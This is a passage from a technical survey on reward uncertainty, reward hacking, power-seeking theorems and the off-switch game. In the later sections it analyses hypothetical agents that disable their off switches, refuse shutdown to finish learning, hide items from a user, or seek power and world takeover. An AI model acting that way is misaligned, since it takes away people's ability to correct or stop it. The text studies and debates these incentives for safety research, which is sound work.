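Newer work applies similar ideas to systems that have one approximate reward function, called a proxy, and no explicit list of alternatives. An agent that optimizes a proxy hard enough may find behavior that scores well but is actually bad, which researchers call reward hacking.

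#### Every reward that resembles the proxy

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a reference policy, such as the system's existing behavior. They consider every reward function that has a correlation of r with the proxy in the situations the reference policy visits, and look for the policy with the best worst case. If the true reward is in this set, a new policy improves on the reference policy by at least

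r P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

P is the new policy's average proxy reward, on a scale where the reference policy's proxy reward has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. χ² measures how much the two policies differ in the situations they visit and the actions they take there. The first term is the gain if the proxy can be trusted to degree r, and the second penalizes unfamiliar behavior.

For a policy with P = 1 and χ² = 2, the guaranteed improvement is about 0.46 if r is 0.9. If r is 0.5, the formula gives −0.37, so a cautious agent would do better to keep the reference policy, which scores 0. In situations the reference policy never visits, the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward might be.

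Liu and colleagues note that guarding against the worst hypothesis can make the agent too cautious, so they also test a version that considers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as commuting time and acceleration in a traffic task. This restriction rules out many implausible rewards, but this version's advantage shrank when the true reward depended on features missing from training.

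The researchers tested their methods on traffic control, a pandemic simulation, glucose control, a tomato-watering game and language-model training. The comparison method, ORPO, follows a single proxy with a penalty for departing from the reference policy. The new methods had better worst-case returns, as expected, since they optimize for them. But in the traffic and pandemic tasks, the general version also had the best average and the least variation over a wide range of correlations, with 1,000 possible rewards sampled at each level. The designer still has to choose r, and no established method exists for doing so. The values that worked best ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

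#### Choosing among a language model's answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, study a simpler decision, in which a language model writes N answers to a question, a separate reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. This often works well for small N, but as N grows, the system becomes more likely to find a bad answer that the reward model overrates.

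Their remedy is to lower the scores of unusual answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal signals on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on answers unlike those it trained on, so the system subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the score.

The researchers tested this with a small Llama model on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and a mixed set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

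| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, at the best N | 79.3 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| Reward model, N = 512 | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty, N = 512 | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone, N = 512 | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty helped on all three tests, although the small network had trained only on GSM8K answers. On the other two tests, the system did best when it picked the most typical answer without using the reward model's score, so part of the gain there may come from relying less on a poor reward model.

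Strategy fusion cannot occur in this task because the system makes only one choice. The results support caution about an unreliable score, but they do not show what caution does in a task with several steps.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

An agent can also be cautious without estimating which objectives are likely. Under attainable utility preservation (AUP), the agent pursues its given reward while changing its ability to pursue other goals as little as possible. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) explains that by preserving its ability to pursue arbitrary goals, an agent often preserves its ability to pursue the correct one, even if nobody has specified that goal yet.

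The designer chooses a set of auxiliary reward functions and an action ∅ that means "do nothing". The agent's reward for taking action a in state s becomes

R(s, a) − κ × average over i of |Qᵢ*(s, a) − Qᵢ*(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ* is the optimal value of an action under auxiliary reward i, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the absolute value, the penalty applies equally to gaining and losing an ability. The auxiliary rewards can be random. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls it surprising that random rewards, which carry no information about the correct objective, still produce cautious and effective behavior.

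#### Two grid tests

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in two small grids in which the agent should reach a goal. In Options, it can get there by pushing a crate into a corner, where the crate stays stuck. In Damage, it can bump into a person walking back and forth. The given reward depends only on whether the agent is at the goal.

The agent acted for ten steps and was then assumed to learn the true reward. Its score was the true reward from those steps plus the discounted optimal value of the state it had reached. The researchers compared AUP with an ordinary agent that simply maximized the given reward, and neither agent knew the true rewards used for scoring. For 1,000 randomly generated true rewards, the results were:

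| Grid | AUP scored higher | Mean advantage | Median advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | 780 times | 15.59 | 10.27 |
| Damage | 493 times | 1.22 | −0.03 |

AUP was clearly better in Options. In Damage it did better about half the time, and its average gain was positive because of large gains in a minority of cases. Turner and colleagues do not know why the results differ between the grids.

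They also tried the reward that the designer presumably had in mind, which penalizes the side effect. AUP led by 472 in Options and 495 in Damage, as expected of a method designed for such cases. When they reversed that reward to make the side effect desirable, AUP trailed by only 2 in Options and 20 in Damage, so it had given up little reward to keep the option of doing the opposite.

#### Options the agent may never use

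AUP's penalty uses optimal values, as the determinized planner does. This is appropriate in the grid tests because the scoring assumes that the agent really learns its objective after ten steps.

With a silent user, the same values can make the waiting problem return. Suppose the agent at the junction uses AUP with goals A and B as its auxiliary rewards, and waiting counts as doing nothing. Its given reward is the average of the two goals, so each exit is worth 0.5. Leaving by exit A raises the value for goal A from 0.95 to 1 and lowers the value for goal B from 0.95 to 0. The average absolute change is 0.5, so the exit is worth 0.5 − 0.5κ after the penalty. If κ is above 1, the agent waits forever to preserve options it will never be able to use.

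Turner and colleagues proved that some trade-off between the given reward and future options is optimal when a person will reveal the objective later. They did not derive AUP's formula from that result, and they describe the choice of baseline and penalty as "more of an art than a science".

### The case against assuming the worst

Experiments with games suggest that too much caution can make a planner perform worse, even when it makes no false assumption about what it will know. *Overconfidence or Paranoia?* (Parker, Nau and Subrahmanian, 2006) used kriegspiel, a form of chess in which players cannot see each other's pieces and a referee tells them about captures and illegal moves.

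"Overconfidence or Paranoia? Search in Imperfect-Information Games" compares two programs. The paranoid program assumes that the opponent has always made, and always will make, the move that is worst for the program. The overconfident program assumes that the opponent moves at random. Each must pick one move for all the positions it cannot tell apart, so neither commits strategy fusion, and the second program is overconfident only about its opponent's skill.

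The programs had 30 seconds per move. Each cell gives the percentage of games that the overconfident program won and lost, and the rest were draws:

| Paranoid program looks ahead | Overconfident: 1 move | 2 moves | 3 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 move | 8–1 | 15–2 | 12–2 |
| 2 moves | 22–4 | 19–5 | 16–17 |
| 3 moves | 24–4 | 31–4 | 16–14 |

The overconfident program did better in eight of the nine pairings, though two were nearly even. The paranoid program rejects a move that wins in thousands of possible positions if the move loses in one and a safer move exists. In kriegspiel, nearly every move loses in some possible position, so the program can rate all moves equally bad and choose no better than at random. When it looked one move ahead, it won only 5% of its games against an opponent that moved at random, compared with about 6% for a random player against the same opponent.

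Parker and colleagues also played both programs against HS, an earlier program that treats kriegspiel as a collection of ordinary chess games, much as PIMC treats bridge. The overconfident program won more games than it lost when it looked one move ahead (19% to 5%) or two (16% to 7%), but lost more than it won when it looked three ahead. The paranoid program never won more than it lost. Not assuming that the board is visible was therefore not enough to beat HS if the program was also too pessimistic, although the programs differed in other ways.

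In a larger study, *Paranoia versus Overconfidence in Imperfect-Information Games*, Parker, Nau and Subrahmanian varied the share of moves hidden from each player in two kinds of artificial game and a simplified version of kalah, a board game with seeds and pits. Overconfident play usually did better, and in kalah its advantage generally grew as more moves were hidden. Paranoid play won in kalah only when players could see most or all of the moves. The researchers also constructed some small games in which paranoid play beats overconfident play and others in which overconfident play wins.

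Jamroga, in *A Defense Model for Games with Incomplete Information*, similarly criticizes the best-defence model for assuming all-knowing opponents, which makes a program too cautious for many games. Jamroga proposes that the program instead expect opponents to play as well as their actual knowledge allows.

The same problem can arise with reward hypotheses. If Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant guarded against every house that was still possible, it would build nothing, because any block it placed would be wrong for some of those houses. A method such as BROIL can reduce this problem by evaluating plans over the worst few percent of the belief, so very unlikely houses have little influence.

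An agent with an imperfect reward function faces a danger that a kriegspiel program does not. When the agent searches hundreds of answers for the highest score, the search favors answers that the score overrates. In kriegspiel, the hidden position does not become worse because the program rates a move highly. Caution is therefore more justified for the agent, and the case for it grows with the number of options the agent searches.

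## Does uncertainty about the objective make an agent seek power?

An agent that may learn its objective later has a reason to keep its options open until then. Power is often defined as the ability to achieve many different goals, so an agent may seek power just because it is unsure of its objective. How strongly it does so depends on its planner, because planners assign different values to keeping options open.

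### A formal measure of power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; published 2021) defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives power because it helps with many goals, while a person in restraints has little power because most goals are out of reach. The paper measures this ability by average optimal value, which is the amount an agent could earn from a state if it knew its reward function, averaged over many reward functions.

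They adjust this average in two ways. They subtract the reward of the current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. They also rescale the result, because total reward grows without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of ½, the average of one draw. If the agent can move freely between two states and stay in either, each has a POWER of ⅔, because the agent will settle in the better state and the larger of two draws averages ⅔. If it can move freely among nine states and stay in any of them, each has a POWER of 0.9.

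POWER also depends on the distribution of reward functions. If every reward function gave all nine states the same reward, the choice among them would be worthless and POWER would fall back to ½.

### What the determinized planner climbs

Rearranging the definition gives the average optimal value, written V̄*, in terms of POWER and the mean reward R̄:

V̄*(s) = R̄(s) + (γ / (1 − γ)) × POWER(s)

The determinized planner also works with average optimal values. If rewards depend only on the state, it gives an action in state s the value

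R̄(s) + γ E[V̄*(s′)]

where s′ is the next state. The first term is the same for every action, so the planner picks the action that leads to the highest average optimal value. In other words, it climbs toward states with a high mean reward and high POWER, where POWER uses the agent's own belief as the distribution of reward functions. This identification does not come from the literature, but it follows directly from the two definitions.

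POWER usually dominates the sum when the agent is patient. Its weight is 19 when γ is 0.95 and 99 when γ is 0.99, while the mean reward of the next state always has a weight of 1. If all states have the same mean reward, the planner maximizes POWER.

The junction example shows this climb. To attach its rewards to states, we can move each reward to the state its action leads to and divide it by 0.95, since it now arrives one step later. Without the option to ask, the average optimal values are 1 for the junction, 0.74 for the safe state and 0.53 for each exit. The agent therefore moves to the junction and stays there, because every neighboring state has a lower value. It keeps the ability to reach either goal but never uses it. The junction's mean reward is 0, so all its value comes from POWER.

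### When keeping options open is worth it

Options are useful to an uncertain agent only if it learns its goal in time to use them. Turner and colleagues work out how much weight the agent should give to options in a simple case in their 2022 paper on side effects, which includes the restaurant example. In that case, a person reveals the true reward function with probability p at each step, and the agent learns nothing about it before then.

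The best policy before the message is the one that would be optimal in an ordinary MDP with the reward

R′(s) = (1 − p) R̄(s) + p V̄*(s)

and the discount factor (1 − p)γ. With probability 1 − p, the person stays silent and the agent can expect only the mean reward. With probability p, the message arrives and the agent can earn the optimal value from then on. The discount factor is lower because the agent may not need this policy for much longer. The policy does not have to keep track of time, since the chance of a message is the same at every step.

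As p approaches 0, R′ approaches the mean reward and the discount factor approaches γ, which gives the reward-averaging planner. As p approaches 1, the discount factor approaches 0, so only the next state matters, and that state's score approaches its average optimal value. The determinized planner uses this same rule, so it behaves as if p were 1, although Turner and colleagues do not make this comparison.

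#### The threshold at the junction

Suppose again that the agent at the junction cannot ask. Let V be the value of moving to the junction and waiting there for the message. After each step, the agent has either heard the goal, which is then worth 1, or must continue to wait:

V = γ(p + (1 − p)V), which gives V = pγ / (1 − (1 − p)γ)

With γ = 0.95, this exceeds the safe reward of 0.7 only if p is above about 0.123, which means an average wait of about eight steps. (The earlier threshold of about 15% was slightly higher because it assumed that the user could speak only while the agent was waiting. Here the message can also arrive during the move to the junction.)

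| Chance of a message per step | Best average result from moving | Better first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | safe reward |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | safe reward |
| 0.10 | 0.66 | safe reward |
| 0.123 | 0.70 | equal |
| 0.20 | 0.79 | junction |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | junction |
| 1 | 0.95 | junction |

In the first two rows, an agent that reaches the junction without a message does best by guessing. The determinized planner values moving at 0.95 in every row.

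The threshold falls as the agent becomes more patient. With γ = 0.99, it is about 0.024, so an average wait of up to 42 steps is acceptable. If p is 0, the move is never justified, however patient the agent is, because a guess is still worth only 0.5.

#### An agent with no idea what is good

When p is close to 0, only mean reward matters, unless all states have the same mean reward. Turner and colleagues prove that in that case the best policy maximizes discounted POWER at the time of the message, however small p is. This is because all policies earn the same on average before the message.

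So an agent with a vague belief about its objective has a reason to collect options, while an agent whose belief clearly favors some states has a reason to go to them. In the junction example, the safe reward of 0.7 is good under either goal, so the agent gives it up only if a message is reasonably likely.

### Rewarding gains and penalizing them

Turner and colleagues also rewrite their result as a comparison with a baseline, such as the state the agent would have reached by doing nothing:

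R̄(s) − (p / (1 − p)) × (V̄*(baseline) − V̄*(s))

The agent receives a penalty if its average optimal value is lower than the baseline's and a bonus if it is higher. One unit of average optimal value is worth 0.11 units of reward when p is 0.1 and one unit when p is 0.5.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) looks similar, but the absolute value in its formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. If an agent could pick up extra tools useful for many possible goals, taking them would be the better choice under the theorem, but AUP would discourage it.

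The theorem therefore does not justify AUP's penalty on gains. The theorem's objective is to do as well as possible once the person reveals the goal, and extra ability always helps with that. The penalty needs a separate justification, such as the worry that an agent with more power will be harder for people to control.

Turner and colleagues tested a version of AUP that drops the absolute value and so penalizes gains and rewards losses. It behaved the same as ordinary AUP in both of their test grids, so those experiments don't show whether penalizing losses as well as gains makes a difference.

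### Two kinds of ignorance

The distribution of reward functions in these formulas can stand for two different things. It can describe an outside observer's uncertainty about an agent that has one fixed goal and knows what it is. It can also describe an agent's uncertainty about its own goal. The same formula measures POWER in both cases, but it supports different claims about behavior:

| | The observer is uncertain | The agent is uncertain |
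|---|---|---|
| What the agent pursues | one fixed goal | the best result across several possible goals |
| Why it might gather options | they help with its particular goal | it may need them once it learns its goal |
| What a prediction depends on | which goals agents are likely to have | the agent's belief, its planner and what it will learn |

An example from Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* shows the difference. An agent is offered five different prizes, one per day. Each day it can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Each prize is equally likely to be the agent's favorite. An observer who doesn't know the favorite should expect the agent to wait on the first day with 80% probability, since only one of the five prizes is available that day.

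Now suppose the agent itself doesn't know which prize is valuable and never will. Each prize has a one-in-five chance of being the valuable one, so a Bayes-optimal agent that prefers earlier rewards takes the first. The determinized planner waits until the fourth day and then takes a prize with the same one-in-five chance. The observer correctly predicts that agents that know their goals usually wait, but this gives an uncertain agent no reason to wait.

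The reward-averaging planner behaves like the agent in the first column of the table, because it merges its hypotheses into one fixed goal. It may still gather resources that help it pursue that goal, but not to prepare for the possibility that its goal turns out to be different.

### Counting reward functions

The best-known formal results about power-seeking concern an observer's uncertainty. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with a simplified version of Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills it. If it goes right, it can end up with either a cherry or an apple.

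Suppose the three outcomes have values of 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to assign these values to death, the cherry and the apple. Death is best in two of them, and survival is best in the other four, or two-thirds. The same proportion holds for any three different values.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They compare two actions that lead to separate parts of an environment. If the first part contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the second, the first action is optimal for at least as many arrangements of the rewards as the second action. Similarly, states with more options have at least as much POWER under most arrangements.

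An exact copy is a strict requirement. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" also proves a more widely applicable result for agents that care only about their average reward in the very long run. This result compares only the places where the agent could end up. A state that the agent can never leave offers just one such place, so these agents tend to avoid it.

Even then, seeking POWER is not always optimal for most reward functions. POWER is an average, so a few reward functions with very large gains can raise it. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which going to a high-POWER state is suboptimal for most reward functions.

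#### Agents that are not optimal

No real agent plans perfectly, so Turner and Tadepalli extend the counting argument to other decision procedures. They call a procedure retargetable from a set of outcomes A to another set B if rearranging its settings can change any choice of A into a choice of B. If there are n distinct ways of doing this for every such choice, at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A.

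For example, a player in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* can start by moving down or by taking one of four other actions. A program that picks the action with the highest immediate reward moves down if that action has the highest reward. Swapping this reward with that of any other action changes the choice, so at least four times as many reward settings lead to another action as to moving down. A program that always moves down, regardless of its reward settings, is not retargetable.

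Because the criterion applies to many kinds of agent, it is weak evidence about any one of them. It also covers a program that picks at random, which is more likely to choose from the larger set because that set is larger. To predict what a trained agent will do, we also need to know which settings training is likely to produce.

The argument also extends to a determinized planner whose belief we don't know, though the original papers don't discuss this case. Rearranging the rewards in the planner's belief rearranges the average optimal values too. If one state offers a copy of all of another's options plus some extra ones, at least half of the arrangements that distinguish between the two states give the first state a higher average optimal value. Most such planners would therefore move toward states with more options, whether or not they will ever learn their goal.

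### Objections to the power-seeking argument

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's 2022 dissertation, predicts from these theorems that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. Several philosophers have since argued that the theorems support a much weaker conclusion.

#### Useful to have, but not worth pursuing

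Gallow distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become one, because the attempt takes time and will probably fail. Even extra options can have a drawback, since a longer menu takes longer to read.

Gallow then considers a superintelligent agent with random desires. In any single decision between two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one, so its desires give us no reason to expect it to choose the action that gains resources.

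The result changes when the agent makes a sequence of decisions. An agent with random desires is then more likely to choose actions that can lead to further choices, as in the prize example. It is also somewhat more likely to preserve its own desires and to prefer actions with predictable results. So Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues that options matter, but denies that this amounts to a tendency to seek power or survive.

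In a version of Russian roulette, a safe action keeps the agent alive but ends the game, while a risky action kills it with a probability of one in six and otherwise gives it the same choice again. Other things being equal, the agent is more likely to take the risk, because that can lead to more choices. Similarly, a world without people might give the agent fewer decisions to make, since other agents constantly create new decisions for it.

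This bias toward further choices rests on the assumption that the agent will know what it wants when it makes them. For an agent uncertain of its objective, the revelation theorem adds this missing condition by weighting options by p.

#### No ranking of power fits every goal

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the claim. Tarsney treats a position as powerful if it gives an agent a wide choice of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over final outcomes. The agent's goals are random, with no built-in preference for any outcome. "Wide" can mean several things, and each definition leads to a different prediction about how the agent will choose between positions A and B:

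| A gives more power than B if | A random agent is |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery B does, and more | more likely to choose A |
| A extends B's lotteries in every direction | almost certain to choose A |
| A offers every lottery B does, and more, after a relabeling of outcomes | at least as likely to choose A |
| A extends B's lotteries in every direction, after a relabeling of outcomes | more likely to choose A |

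The first two definitions support a real tendency to seek power, but they are very strict. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither option leads to a more powerful position under these definitions.

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions can predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose a restaurant will serve one of four dishes at random. In one position, an agent can remove any one dish from the menu, which leaves each of the others with a chance of ⅓. In the other, it can raise the chance of one dish to ½, which leaves each of the others with a chance of ⅙.

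| What the diner wants | Remove a dish | Promote a dish |
|---|---|---|
| Anything except one dish | 100% | 83% |
| Only one dish | 33% | 50% |

The table gives the chance of a satisfactory meal. An easily pleased diner wants the power to prevent one bad outcome, while a picky diner wants the power to promote one good outcome. An observer who does not know which kind is more common cannot say which position is more attractive.

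Given a distribution over reward functions, POWER ranks every pair of states. Choosing that distribution is a serious problem for an observer who knows almost nothing about an agent's goals. It is less of a problem when the agent itself is uncertain of its goals, because its own belief supplies the distribution. A determinized planner always has a complete ranking, though that ranking may overstate what its options are worth.

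Tarsney finds the argument for power-seeking much stronger when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. An agent with nearly any goal would benefit from such power, unless its prospects are already very good or the attempt would mean giving up a great deal. In a world with many competing agents, where none can hope for that much control, the tendency to seek power may be of little use in predicting what an agent will do.

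#### What the counts leave out

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often run together:

- Power would help agents to achieve many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- They are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, people would permanently lose control of the future.

Most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. An argument that AI agents would cause a catastrophe has to show that they would lack such competing concerns. In Thorstad's view, the theorems show only that agents tend to put themselves in a better position to achieve their goals, and those goals could include helping humanity.

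Thorstad also questions whether we can learn much about behavior by counting arrangements of rewards. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the values would produce a robber, but that does not mean the person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the person's options greatly increases the number of arrangements that favor a crime, but it hardly increases the chance that this person will commit one.

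In the Dreamland example, designers give an agent access to a large network of harmless states, where it does nothing but count sheep and can never leave. The theorems imply that most reward functions favor entering the network if it is large enough. If agents would in fact enter, this would be an easy way to make them harmless. If they would instead see that the states are much alike, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

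These objections have less force when the agent is uncertain about its own goal. The agent uses its belief about the goal to make decisions, so we don't have to assume that training picks the goal at random. If the agent considers the rewards of 99 freely connected sheep-counting states to be independent random numbers between 0 and 1, Dreamland has a POWER of 0.99. If it believes that they all have the same unknown reward, the POWER is only ½. This difference is a reason to examine how the agent's hypotheses group states together.

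Thorstad also argues that language models understand human values well enough to avoid crude mistakes. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The dissertation had already answered this kind of argument by noting that an AI may know what people want without acting on it. A model's answers are good evidence of what it understands but weaker evidence of what it would do as an agent.

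### When a learner mistakes means for ends

An agent can also pursue power because it misunderstands what people value. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Alice may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, vegetables are only a means to health, and a helpful assistant would look for a healthier ice cream.

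Common methods of learning rewards from people's choices assume that people judge a sequence of events only by the rewards within it, but people also consider what it will lead to. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps with the future in mind, a learner using such a method can mistake a state's whole long-term value for its immediate reward, even with unlimited data.

They use a three-stage task to show how much damage this can do. The agent waits in a common state, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward, and then returns to the start. It can also stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

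Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the agent waits 50 steps on average before it can move on. A full cycle then takes 52 steps and earns 99, or about 1.9 per step. Now suppose the learner gives the intermediate state a reward of 5 because people seem to value reaching it. Under this reward function, a full cycle earns about 2.0 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5. The agent therefore stays there forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

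Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a small fixed share of long-term value into the reward function causes this failure when the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough. They expect similar failures in more complex environments where people can reach their real goals only occasionally but can stay at a useful intermediate stage for a long time.

Money, influence and open options are useful steps toward many human goals, so a learner that treats them as ends could produce an agent that seeks power for its own sake. Such an agent may be completely certain of its objective. Like the determinized planner at the junction, it ends up holding a position that is valuable only as a means, but it does so by planning correctly with the wrong reward function. The determinized planner has the right reward hypotheses but is wrong about what it will learn.

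Keeping several reward hypotheses could help if they included both explanations of Alice's choice, because the assistant could then ask whether she likes vegetables. But Marklund and colleagues warn that perfectly separating means from ends may be too difficult, and that even small errors can cause the problem.

### Whether the agent's options come at people's expense

An agent can have high POWER without taking power away from anyone. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested, so each has complete control over the order. Power becomes at least partly a contest when people want different things and won't give way, because one person can get their way only if the others can't prevent it.

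Turner and colleagues conjecture in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that patient agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of others. They do not prove this, and write that they "do not yet formally understand if, when, or why" seeking POWER disempowers other agents. But they cite earlier experiments in which agents that reduced a person's range of possible actions behaved like adversaries, while agents that increased it were helpful.

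In an assistance game, the person and the agent share a reward function, but they can still come into conflict because the agent acts on its hypotheses about that function, and these may leave out something the person wants. An extension of the kitchen robot example can illustrate the problem, though this extension does not come from the literature.

Suppose the user reaches for the last onions to make a salad, which is not among the robot's hypotheses. The robot can hide the onions and keep the option of making soup or curry, or let the user have them and make an omelette. What it expects to gain by hiding them depends on its planner:

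| Planner | Value with onions | Value without onions | Gain from hiding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinized | 9 | 6.3 | 2.7 |
| Bayes-optimal, user speaks in time with probability ½ | 7.2 | 6.3 | 0.9 |
| Bayes-optimal, silent user | 6.3 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Reward-averaging | 6.3 | 6.3 | 0 |

The determinized planner has the strongest incentive to take control of the onions. If the user is silent, this incentive comes entirely from strategy fusion, and better planning removes it. A Bayes-optimal robot still has an incentive to take control of the onions when the user might name a dish in time, because they would then be useful under both of its hypotheses. To remove that incentive, the robot would need hypotheses that include the salad or give weight to the user's freedom to choose.

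The revelation theorem leaves out another possible conflict. It assumes that the person's message arrives at a random time that does not depend on the agent's actions, so the agent can neither block the message nor make it arrive sooner. Turner and colleagues warn in the 2022 paper that this assumption may fail in practice. An agent that shares an environment with people might prevent them from correcting it in order to keep pursuing its present objective, or it might travel too far away for anyone to reach it easily.

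## Does such an agent still accept correction?

An agent can have good reason to keep its options open but no reason to let people correct it. We can't tell from the revelation theorem whether it has a reason to accept correction, because in the theorem the message arrives whatever the agent does. Turner and colleagues warn that a real agent might prevent correction. To study the agent's incentive to accept correction, we need a model in which it chooses whether to let people correct it.

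### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that is considering an act. The act has a value U to a person, who knows U. The robot does not. It moves first and has three choices:

- act at once and bypass the person, for a reward of U
- propose the act and wait, so that the person can either allow it, for a reward of U, or switch the robot off, for a reward of 0
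- switch itself off, for a reward of 0.

The person and the robot share the reward, as in any assistance game. A rational person allows the act if U is at least 0, so waiting always produces the larger of U and 0. Its advantage over the best the robot can do alone is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value, since the person's decision reveals whether U is positive.

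*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) repeats an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An assistant called Rob could book Alice an expensive hotel, whose value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with all values equally likely. Booking it without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice approves 60% of the time, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, Rob is more confident that Alice would want the hotel and gains only a little by asking, which is worth 40.5 compared with 40 for booking without asking.

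### Which planners defer

The planners compared earlier do not all behave this way. Suppose, in a made-up example, that the act is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, that consulting the person reduces the payoff by 0.5, and that there is no discounting.

| Option | If the act is good | If the act is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
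| Consult the person | 9.5 | −0.5 | 5.5 |

The Bayes-optimal planner and the determinized planner both consult the person. The determinized planner values all three options correctly because none of them leaves it with a later choice.

The reward-averaging planner acts without asking. It replaces the act's unknown value with the mean, 2, so it treats a veto as an accident that has a 40% chance of destroying something worth 2. It therefore values consulting at 0.6 × 2 − 0.5 = 0.7, less than the 2 it expects from acting immediately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point by comparing a person who presses the off switch with a bolt of lightning. A robot has no reason to leave itself exposed to lightning, because whether lightning strikes does not depend on whether the act is good.

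An agent that uses Thompson sampling doesn't consult the person either. If it draws the hypothesis that the act is good, it acts, and otherwise it switches itself off. It earns 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average. An agent that is unsure of its objective will therefore defer only if its planner treats the person's decision as evidence.

### A free option to postpone

A variant of this problem gives the agent a fourth option, which is to disable its off switch without penalty, wait one step, and then decide alone whether to act or switch itself off.

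If the agent learns nothing while it waits, its best choice afterward is to act, so postponing is worth 2. The determinized planner assumes it will know by then whether the act is good. It expects to get 10 if the act is good and 0 if it is bad, for an average of 0.6 × 10 = 6. This is more than the 5.5 it expects from consulting, so the agent disables its switch. If it must decide at the next step, it acts, which is worth 3.5 less than consulting. If it can postpone again, it does so forever and gets 0.

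As at the junction, the planner assumes the answer will come anyway, so it counts only the reward lost by consulting. The calculation doesn't reward avoiding the person, and if consulting lost no reward, it would tie with postponing at 6. But any loss makes the agent remove its off switch. A little discounting doesn't help, since a discount factor of 0.95 lowers the value of postponing only to 5.7.

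A Bayes-optimal agent can make the same choice for a better reason. Let r be the chance that it learns from some other source, before it has to decide, whether the act is good. Postponing is then really worth

6r + 2(1 − r) = 2 + 4r

which is more than 5.5 if r is above 0.875. The determinized planner behaves as if r were always 1. Better planning removes the incentive to disable the switch when the agent has little prospect of learning elsewhere, but not when that prospect is good.

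Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In their game, the robot can learn about the objective only from the person's use of the switch. They write that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the absence of other sources as a third condition for deference, after well-calibrated uncertainty and a person whose decisions are good evidence of what they want.

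### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed this loophole into a general objection called the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that defers because the person knows more will stop deferring once it has learned everything it can. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist being switched off now, so it can finish learning and then pursue its objective itself.

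*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with an AI that considers it equally likely that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer reaches for the off switch. The AI concludes that blue paperclips were wrong. It could now pick one of the other two theories or make half of each, but either way it expects to achieve only half of the possible value. If it lets itself be switched off, people will pursue what they really want. By its own standards, the AI should prefer this if people would achieve more than half of the possible value.

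But the AI can do better still by refusing to shut down, finding out which theory is right, and then filling the universe with red paperclips. People want neither paperclips nor staples, but no theory the AI considers allows for that.

Russell replied that such an AI is certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. An AI that started out considering many possible goals would keep observing, ask permission and act cautiously. He also argued that a small error need not matter. If pursuing the AI's version of human values gave people 99.9% of what the true version would, they would still be far better off than they would be through their own efforts.

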